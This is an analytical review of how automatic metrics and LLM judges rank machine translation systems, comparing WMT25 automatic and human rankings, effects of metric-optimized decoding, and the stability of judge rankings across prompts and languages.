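In 2025 the organizers published an automatic ranking, AutoRank, before the human one. AutoRank gives equal weight to five metrics: two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three trained scorers (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi). For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody has established that these metrics work, it uses only chrF++, which counts the characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

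For most languages, human annotators marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. The following counts compare the two published rankings, leaving out the human translations. Where two printed human scores are equal, the counts use the order of the official table.

| Language pair | Automatic winner's place with people | Pairs reversed | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
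| English–Icelandic | 4th | 13 of 153 | 92% |
| English–Serbian | 3rd | 19 of 153 | 88% |
| English–Korean | 1st | 20 of 153 | 87% |
| English–Bhojpuri | 1st | 24 of 153 | 84% |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 3rd | 25 of 153 | 84% |
| English–Italian | 4th | 25 of 153 | 84% |
| English–Ukrainian | 4th | 26 of 153 | 83% |
| English–Czech | 2nd | 33 of 171 | 81% |
| Japanese–Chinese | 4th | 30 of 153 | 80% |
| Czech–German | 5th | 38 of 190 | 80% |
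| English–Estonian | 5th | 31 of 153 | 80% |
| English–Russian | 2nd | 37 of 153 | 76% |
| English–Chinese | 2nd | 39 of 153 | 75% |
| English–Japanese | 7th | 39 of 153 | 75% |
| English–Maasai | 5th | 58 of 153 | 62% |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 13th | 93 of 153 | 39% |

The automatic and human rankings had different winners in 14 of the 16 language pairs, and they ordered 550 of the 2,503 pairs of systems (22%) differently. In 13 of the 14 cases, people rated their winner significantly higher than the automatic winner. The exception is Italian, where the top four systems were too close to separate. The organizers tested only the differences in human ratings for significance, so we can't tell from the official tables how many of the 550 reversals are statistically reliable.

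Most of the changes in winner involve one system. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small model from the Hunyuan family, came first on AutoRank in every language pair except Bhojpuri, but people ranked it first only in Korean. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest human score of any machine system in 13 language pairs. With Shy-hunyuan-MT removed from both rankings, the winner changes in 8 language pairs instead of 14. The share of system pairs that reverse order stays at 22%, so the disagreement lower in the rankings has other causes.

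The worst result was for Egyptian Arabic, where the metrics and the people were grading different things. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and annotators gave them very low scores. They gave GPT-4.1 a score of 77.0 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2. CometKiwi's input doesn't specify which language or dialect the user asked for, and it ranked 126 of the 153 system pairs in the opposite order from people. A team choosing a system for Egyptian users by CometKiwi alone would have picked one that people considered nearly useless. GPT-4.1 as a judge reversed only 35 pairs, probably because the judge prompt names the target language.

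Maasai is a different problem because no system scored above 10 out of 100. Even the human translation scored 9.6, so there was little quality to rank. Without these two languages, 18% of pairs are reversed.

The organizers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would grade. They took the eight highest-ranked small open systems, then filled the remaining places from the top of the list. This probably makes AutoRank look less accurate than it is, because annotators never graded many of the weakest systems, which are the easiest to tell from the best. A good system with a very low automatic score would also have gone unnoticed.

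### Systems that optimize for a metric

The organizers had expected problems at the top of the ranking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that AutoRank might favor systems that use reranking. Such a system produces several candidate translations and keeps the one that a metric scores highest. In a variant called Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, the system uses a metric to compare the candidates with each other and keeps the one that agrees best with the rest.

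Here is why this helps on the metric more than it helps the reader. Suppose the candidates for a sentence vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 4. The metric's scores then have a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten candidates will score about 1.54 standard deviations above average, or 7.7 points. Only 9/25 of that gain is quality, because quality accounts for 9/25 of the variance. The other 4.9 points are lucky errors. Now compare this system, A, with a system B that writes only one translation but is 5 points better to begin with:

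| Scored by | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| The metric that chose A's translations | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| A similar metric (errors correlated at 0.5) | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| A metric with unrelated errors | 2.8 | 5.0 |

B is better, but A scores higher on the metric it used and on a similar one. Adding more metrics to an average helps only if their errors differ, and Kocmi and colleagues note that trained metrics correlate highly with each other.

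Training a model to raise a metric's score has the same effect. The WMT25 findings suggest that this explains Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall, since its training rewarded high scores from XCOMET-XXL and from a judge built on DeepSeek V3. AutoRank contains a smaller XCOMET and two judges that use the same method, GEMBA. The organizers included GEMBA partly to reduce the bias toward reranking, but some teams had used it as a training signal.

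Other systems fit the pattern. Human evaluators ranked Yolu, which used Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, lower than AutoRank did in all 12 of its language pairs. In2x, which also used it, fell from 2nd on AutoRank to 12th in the human ranking for English–Japanese, and from 2nd to 11th for Japanese–Chinese. Human evaluators ranked Claude 4, a general-purpose model that the organizers simply prompted, higher than AutoRank did in 13 of 16 pairs and lower in none. In Russian, they significantly preferred it to CommandA-WMT, although AutoRank had placed Claude 4 12th and CommandA-WMT 2nd.

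But optimizing for a metric doesn't always make a system rank lower with human evaluators than with metrics. Algharb used both reranking and Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, yet human evaluators ranked it higher than the metrics did in 9 of its 12 language pairs, and it came first in English–Chinese. Some of the gain from choosing among candidate translations is real, as in the table above.

Language model judges are now open to the same problem. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a series of candidate translations, has language models compare them in pairs, and keeps the one with the most wins. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere evaluated its translation model with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, because the scores from trained scorers no longer matched human ratings well. If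 one model helps to choose a system's translations and a similar model then grades them, the grade will be too high for the reason described above.

### Which metrics rank systems best

The 2025 contest for metrics supports the move to judges, at least for ranking systems, which is what matters when choosing one. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that large language models were best at ranking translation systems, as measured by Soft Pairwise Accuracy. On single passages, however, older reference-based metrics such as chrF and BERTScore did better than the judges. The organizers call this surprising and can't fully explain it.

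A judge's design can affect many individual scores without changing the ranking. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) presents a judge that makes several passes over each translation. The last pass, which checks consistency, changed 2,726 of 26,885 scores, but no two systems swapped places.

Metrics that use references also depend on the references being right. *REBEAL* (2026) damaged the references in seven ways and ranked nine translation systems again. Five kinds of damage changed the order of at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems. Swapping names reversed 8 pairs each for chrF and BERTScore (tau 0.56), but only 2 or 3 for two trained scorers. References in the wrong language shifted the trained scorers' rankings but hardly affected chrF's.

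This may matter more in future contests. According to WMT (2026), the references for the 2026 metrics task are machine translations that people have corrected, or that the organizers have selected and reviewed automatically. A metric that rewards overlap with such a reference could favor the system that produced the original draft.

### A benchmark whose ranking stayed the same

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* uses no reference translations. A model translates an English passage through four languages in turn and back into English. A judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the result with the original and subtracts points for errors. The benchmark has 200 passages and eight language sequences, and the main score is the share of translations that reach 80 points. The ranking of models hardly changed under two other scoring rules or with a different judge.

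That is useful evidence of agreement, but agreement was easier to reach here than at WMT. Two of the three rules, the share above 80 points and the average, are based on the same error counts. The 22 models' scores also range from 5% to 87%, so most pairs are far apart. In WMT's English–Ukrainian results, all 18 systems are within 11 points of each other on a 100-point scale.

The benchmark's ranking of six models also correlates at 0.94 with user votes on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models. The two rankings differ only in the order of one pair of adjacent models. The same votes had correlations of −0.09 with a multilingual mathematics test and −0.26 with a multilingual knowledge test. Those tests measure other skills, so a model that tops them may be a poor choice for writing in another language.

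Changing the languages did reverse the ranking of some pairs of models. Gemma-4-31B without extended reasoning passed 90.0% of the time on the South Asian sequence, against 74.0% for GLM-5 with reasoning. On the North European sequence, GLM-5 led by 79.5% to 61.5%. Both gaps are about four standard errors even if we ignore the pairing of passages. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain them, although we picked this example after looking at the table. We can't tell from these results which language is responsible, because weakness in one language can make a model fail the whole sequence.

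### Errors in the human rankings

Pairwise accuracy treats the human order as correct, so any error by the annotators counts against the metric. In WMT25, the correlation between annotators who graded the same passages was 0.17 for Maasai, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese. These were the three lowest correlations, and the same languages have three of the four lowest accuracies in the table above. Averaging over hundreds of passages removes much of this noise, but probably not all of it.

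Some errors affect particular systems and don't average out. Serbian has two alphabets, and the task asked for Cyrillic, but some systems wrote in Latin letters. Annotators often marked every word of these translations as an error and gave them scores anywhere from 10 to 90. A researcher who regraded 40 of the documents concluded that two such systems, UvA-MT and CUNI-SFT, might deserve better scores.

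*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two human rankings. Professional translators regraded some of the WMT25 English–Japanese translations, with up to four versions of a text on the screen at once. Showing three at a time gave the most stable ranking and cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds. The 2026 contest adopted the method.

The human translation ranked first in the official ranking but between third and fifth in the new grading, depending on how many versions the translators saw together. Mistral-Medium fell from third among the nine machine systems in the official scores to sixth when translators saw three versions at a time.

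Five of the 36 pairs of machine systems are reversed between those two human rankings, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4, whose printed official scores are equal. AutoRank reverses 3 pairs relative to the official ranking and 4 relative to the new one. For these nine systems, AutoRank therefore agrees with the human rankings about as well as they agree with each other. But the nine don't include Shy-hunyuan-MT, In2x or KIKIS, which AutoRank overrated most in Japanese, and the new grading covered only 97 passages. Still, 100% accuracy is not a realistic target, and some of the 550 reversals must be the annotators' mistakes.

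### From rival systems to prompts

WMT compares systems without varying the prompt. The organizers gave every general-purpose language model the same zero-shot instructions, which they note may have hurt models trained to expect a particular wording, such as TowerPlus and EuroLLM. WMT's 22% reversal rate therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a choice between prompts.

Prompts for the same model often produce similar translations with small score gaps, and small gaps are unreliable. At a gap of half a BLEU point, accuracy is only about 55%. But two prompts for one model have more in common than two rival systems, and *Navigating the Metrics Maze* found BLEU far more reliable for closely related systems.

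The second point holds only if the prompts aim at the same kind of translation. An improved version of a system usually tries to do the same job better, but a prompt that describes the audience and purpose asks for a different style, which metrics may score as a loss. Lai and Li's translation brief scored 2.2 BLEU points below the bare instruction, but the translators preferred the brief. A gap of that size matches the human order 75% to 80% of the time in the Microsoft data and about 90% of the time for related systems. The thresholds come from much larger test sets than Lai and Li's four editorials, so one exception doesn't refute them.

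Picking a prompt by its score is also a mild form of optimizing for a metric. A team that tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest COMET score selects partly for quality and partly for whatever COMET overrates, as a reranking system does with ten candidate translations. A second trained metric may overrate the same things. A better check would be to have people grade translations of new texts from the top two or three prompts.

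## Experiments that change the judge, its prompt or its language

An LLM judge's score depends on the judge model, its prompt and the language used. Changing any of these creates a new metric, which may rank the same systems differently. Most experiments that make such changes rank the judges or the judge prompts, as Mahmood and colleagues do. Only a few check whether the ranking of the evaluated systems changes.

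### Nine judge prompts and four judges

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* ranks nine strategies for prompting a judge model. They include a plain English instruction, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, an expert role, and instructions in the language of the text. Four open models (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) graded translations, summaries, answers and math solutions in 27 languages on a scale from 1 to 5, producing more than a million scores.

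The choice of judge explains 8.7% of the variance in these scores, the choice of prompt 1.2%, and the interaction between the two 5.6%. Because the interaction is much larger than the effect of the prompt alone, a prompt that raises one judge's scores may well lower another's.

Much of this interaction may come from a single combination. With the plain prompt, Gemma scored answers to questions at 2.29 on average, while average scores on that task were generally above 4.5. With the other prompts, its scores were similar to those of the other judges. In a table of four judges and nine prompts, one unusual cell is enough to make the interaction three times as large as the prompt effect, even if the other 35 cells are identical. In the study, the interaction is a little under five times as large as the prompt effect.

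The same combination affects the study's most striking result. Instructions in the language of the text raised Gemma's scores by 0.83 on average and lowered Aya's by 0.32, compared with the plain English prompt:

| Language | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Hausa | −1.56 | +1.19 | −0.19 | +0.07 |
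| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Igbo | +0.02 | +0.48 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The baseline for Gemma's gain is the one prompt that gave the model unusually low scores, so the gain might be much smaller against a different English prompt. Aya's loss comes entirely from Persian, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. In the other 15 languages, its average change is zero. The prompts also differ in more than language. For example, the published Catalan version calls the judge an expert, but the plain English prompt does not. Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, so poor translations may explain part of the effect.

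The study also asks whether the judges agree on the order of the prompts, ranked by the average score that each one produces. The table gives the average Spearman's rho between pairs of judges, with languages grouped by how much training data they have:

| Task | High | Middle | Low-middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Summarization | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
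| Question answering | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

The fall from 0.46 to 0.04 in translation, which the paper emphasizes, isn't steady, and in summarization the judges disagree most in the high-resource languages. Ceiling effects make many of these figures hard to interpret. Apart from one set of machine translations, the graded texts were human-written references. In translation and question answering, these references averaged above 4.5 out of 5, so tiny differences in score can determine how the prompts rank.

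A prompt can also be generous without being accurate. The machine translations, in 11 African languages, came with human scores, so prompts can be ranked by how well the judge's scores agree with people's. These are the correlations (rho) for four of the strategies:

| Judge prompt | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert role | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| English, with a note on the text's language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
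| Language of the text | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Translate into English, then grade | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

We calculate an average rho of 0.53 between the judges' rankings of the prompts in this table. The judges seem to agree much more on which prompts are accurate than on which produce high scores, although there are only four prompts. The expert role works best for three of the four judges. Instructions in the language of the text work best for Gemma and worst for Aya, so that part of the reversal also appears in accuracy.

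These results don't show whether the judge prompt changes which system ranks first, since a prompt that adds 0.83 to every system's score wouldn't change their order. The study doesn't rank the systems that produced the machine translations, and it leaves that question to future work. Its results may also not apply to ordinary outputs. When the judges graded real model outputs in a smaller test, their average scores fell by 0.7 to 1.1 points, and Aya went from slightly stricter than Qwen 32B to more lenient.

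### Which judge agrees best with people

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) ranks judges by their agreement with human preferences. Its benchmark contains 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer, or declared a tie, on each of five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges did the same under three versions of the judge prompt. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie), so a judge can't do well just by choosing the most common one.

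Seven languages and five criteria give 35 rankings of the judges for each prompt. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 cases (11%), and never for naturalness or overall quality. The rest of the ranking was more stable, with an average tau of 0.59 between prompts, which means that about one pair of judges in five changed order.

The strongest judges' scores changed little with the prompt. Averaged over languages and criteria, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied by less than one point across the three prompts, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's score varied by 8.4. The top-ranked judge can still change often because several judges have similar scores and each case outside English rests on 200 comparisons or fewer. Under the prompts chosen for the main results, Gemini led with 49.4, followed by GPT-5 with 46.8 and Qwen3-32B with 46.5.

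An average over seven languages can also hide larger changes in individual languages. In Hindi, Gemini scored 65.5, 60.1 and 66.4 under the three prompts, ranking first under two of them and fourth under the other.

Some changes in rank have little to do with how well a model judges. In English, Phi-4-mini ranked second of the twelve judges under one prompt and eleventh under another. The scoring program could parse 99% of its verdicts under the first prompt but only 52% under the second, and it counted the rest as errors. This resembles the formatting problems that Hua and colleagues found when scoring rules were too rigid. Unreadable verdicts don't fully explain the changes in rank, though, because Phi-4-mini ranked only ninth under the third prompt, where nearly all its verdicts were readable.

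Older models had more trouble of this kind. *PrExMe!* (Leiter and Eger, 2024) tested over 720 judge prompts with seven open models and ranked them by how well the scores for single translations and summaries matched human scores. Changing the requested scale from "0 to 100" to "-1 to +1" could strongly affect the rankings. But some models consistently worked better with verbal labels and others with numbers. In the first round of tests without worked examples, the program found no usable score in 12.7% of replies and filled in an average. The best judge was Platypus2-70B, which is long out of date, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current judges.

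### The same answers in different languages

A judge that understands two languages equally well should give an answer and its exact translation the same verdict. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested this with five judges, five tasks and 25 languages. Fu and Liu measured each judge's consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating its verdicts on the same item in different languages as if they came from different raters.

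The paper gives an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in its main results table average 0.24 for right-or-wrong verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor training on many languages reliably improved it.

These values sound alarming, but kappa can be low even when a judge almost always gives the same verdict. The formula is

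κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fu and Liu gave the judges only correct reference answers. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of those in XQuAD. Two sets of verdicts with that acceptance rate would agree 95.4% of the time by chance (0.977² + 0.023²), which leaves little room for improvement. From the published kappa, we can work out how often the verdicts actually agreed:

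| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XQuAD questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, WikiLingua summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-4o has the higher kappa, but it changed its verdict between languages about five times as often as GPT-3.5. The tasks differ, so this doesn't make GPT-3.5 the better judge. It does show that a judge with a kappa of 0.3 on correct answers isn't necessarily giving nearly random verdicts.

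Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, used answers of unequal quality, which allows a ranking of the judges by accuracy. The test set, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers in which one clearly follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini rewrote each pair in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English, with orders to preserve every mistake. Four judges then compared the answers in both orders. The accuracy figures give half credit for ties:

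| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts changed, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |

Between 11% and 14% of verdicts changed, but the ranking of the four judges stayed the same in all three conditions, although Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 Mini were practically tied in English. All four lost accuracy in Chinese, by 2.7 to 6.0 points. Many of the changes canceled out. For GPT-4.1 Mini, about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right.

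Some verdicts changed for reasons other than the switch to Chinese. Some translations may have fixed or introduced a mistake, although the rates stayed between 9.1% and 13.8% after Yin removed 19 suspicious items. Judges are also inconsistent within a single language. In the benchmark by Mikhailov and colleagues, swapping the order of the two answers changed about 13% of verdicts even for the two most consistent judges.

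In another test, the judges compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation. They usually declared a tie, but when they chose one, they favored the Chinese version. Claude Haiku chose the Chinese version 15.0% of the time and the English one 2.6% of the time. This bias could reverse the ranking of two systems if one answers in Chinese and the other in English.

### Why inconsistent verdicts can leave a ranking intact

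Suppose that a judge accepts 70% of system A's answers and 60% of system B's in English. Translating the answers flips a share f of its verdicts at random. A's acceptance rate becomes 0.70(1 − f) + 0.30f, and B's changes in the same way, so the expected gap is

10 × (1 − 2f) points.

Random flips therefore shrink the gap but can't reverse it unless the judge changes more than half of its verdicts. A smaller gap is easier for chance to reverse, however, so the number of questions matters. If the errors for A and B are independent, the figures are:

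| Verdicts flipped | Kappa | Expected gap | B ahead, 500 questions | B ahead, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 10.0 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 12% | 0.74 | 7.6 points | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| One third | 0.31 | 3.3 points | 14% | 2% |

Even with a kappa of about 0.3, a large test would almost always put the right system first.

Flips that affect one system more than the other are much more likely to reverse the ranking. Suppose that the judge treats B's answers as before but now rejects 15% of the answers from A that it accepted in English, perhaps because A uses idioms that the judge misreads in the second language. A falls to 59.5% and drops behind B, even though only about 5% of all verdicts have changed. Kappa is 0.89, so this judge is far more consistent than the one that flips a third of its verdicts at random.

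A consistency score therefore can't tell us whether a ranking is safe. That requires the judge's scores for several systems in each language.

### Six models in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* provides such scores. Six models wrote customer-support dialogues from the same kinds of specifications, such as the industry, the customer's problem and the number of messages. GPT-5-mini, instructed in English, graded 100 dialogues per model in each language.

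For grammar, readability and fluency, the six models ranked in the same order by average score in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, apart from one tie.

For coherence, the paper reports a breakdown. Its main text gives a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, and concludes that the judge's assessment of coherence doesn't transfer even between related languages. The average scores published in the same paper show something quite different:

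| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The first four places hardly change, and Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B swap the last two in Hungarian. The appendix contains a third set of correlations, which matches neither the main text nor the averages:

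| Languages | Tau, main text | Tau, appendix | Tau from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian and Hungarian | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.80 |
| Finnish and Hungarian | −0.17 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Estonian and Finnish | not given | −0.38 | 0.87 |

The appendix even describes the order as stable between Finnish and Hungarian, with no reversed pairs. Rounding can't explain the differences, because tau would still be 0.73 if rounding hid a reversal between the two models tied in Hungarian. Noise is also unlikely to explain them. The same three models lead in every language, which fixes the order of nine of the 15 pairs. As long as those nine hold, tau can't fall below 0.20, even if the other six all reverse.

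The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Until someone recalculates the correlations from the released dialogues and code, the negative values are not good evidence of unstable rankings. The averages suggest that the coherence ranking was nearly as stable as the others. Its clearest reversal is also weak, because Command-R leads Llama 3.1 8B by 0.22 in Estonian (about three standard errors) but trails by only 0.06 in Hungarian (less than one standard error).

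The rankings do change on the quality labeled LRA, which stands for label recovery accuracy. The judge reads a dialogue and guesses its specifications, and the score is the share that it gets right. But two of the Estonian results look as if someone had swapped them:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

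The spread of the scores follows the same pattern. If the labels are swapped, correcting them would reduce the reversed pairs between Estonian and Finnish from six to one, by our count from the averages. The Hungarian rankings would still differ, partly because Claude scores 0.75 in Hungarian and 0.36 in Finnish.

Even a real breakdown in the rankings would not prove that the judge caused it. The paper argues that the models worked under the same conditions in every language, so unstable rankings must come from the evaluation. But a model can follow the same specification well in Finnish and badly in Estonian. Llama 3.1 8B's grammar score was 1.61 in Estonian and 2.22 in Finnish, so its lower coherence in Estonian may be real. The paper also notes that each model's dialogues resemble one another about equally in every language, as evidence that the content is comparable. This similarity measures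 variety, and a set of incoherent dialogues could score just as well. The paper concedes that it can't completely rule out real differences in coherence.

The human ratings can't resolve this question. Three native speakers rated 100 Estonian dialogues, with only fair agreement on coherence (kappa 0.385), and nobody rated the Finnish or Hungarian ones. The paper doesn't use the ratings to rank the models.

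When a native speaker translated the judge prompt into Estonian, the coherence ranking stayed the same. The paper reports score differences below 0.05, but its table shows drops of 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 for Command-R. Another check replaced the judge, GPT-5-mini, with five others, including GPT-5.1 and three open models, and the results were nearly identical. However, this check covered only label recovery in Finnish, so it can't show whether a different judge would rank the models differently on coherence.

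A stronger design would have the judge grade careful translations of the same dialogues. If the ranking then changed with the language, the quality of the original writing could not be the cause. Native speakers could also rank the models in all three languages, which would show whether human rankings change in the same way as the judge's.

### When a new judge reorders the models

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compared how people and judges ranked the same 16 models. The models wrote insights and campaign ideas for 100 brands, and 678 marketing professionals cast 11,012 votes between pairs of responses. Rankings from three judge setups correlated weakly and inconsistently with the human ranking, and each judge had its own biases. A team could therefore choose a different model depending on which judge it used.

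These models were unusually easy to reorder because people saw little difference between them. The study converts votes into scores, where a difference of d means the better model wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The scores run from −0.27 to 0.18, so the top model would beat the bottom one in only about 61% of comparisons, and neighboring models are 0.03 apart on average. With this many votes, the standard error of a gap is about 0.07, assuming the votes were spread evenly over the models. A second group of professionals would therefore probably reorder many neighbors too. American voters, for example, favored OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in Australia and the United Kingdom.

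The correlations were probably weak mainly because the judge and the voters had different tastes, as the voters had no list of criteria and chose the response they preferred. Noise in the votes doesn't explain the weak correlations, because the gap between first and last is about six standard errors. A judge that shared the voters' taste should at least separate the top of the ranking from the bottom.

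Models are harder to reorder when their scores are further apart. In the round-trip translation benchmark, for example, using a different judge hardly changed the ranking. Reordering also depends on the task. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, rewording the judge prompt reordered the models on short answers but not on MT-Bench.

A ranking can also stay the same when the judge changes because both judges make the same mistakes. In Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark, the five best judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong about the same pair 69% of the time. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. A majority vote among them scored 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. One annotator chose each label and a second person only reviewed it, so some of these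 apparent errors may be the annotators'.

Asking judges for their reasons doesn't expose these mistakes, because the explanations are clear and fit the wrong verdicts. When people read explanations of verdicts that contradicted the human preference, without seeing the answers, they could tell which verdict the explanation supported in 87% of cases.

Changing the judge is more informative when the first judge is related to one of the systems. Mikhailov and colleagues compared how often a judge chose answers from its own model family with how often people and unrelated judges chose them. In nine of twelve combinations, the judge favored its own family by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. But family membership doesn't reliably predict the direction of the bias, since GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points and was biased against GPT-4's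 by 7.0. Two systems from the same company may therefore swap ranks when a judge from that company is replaced.
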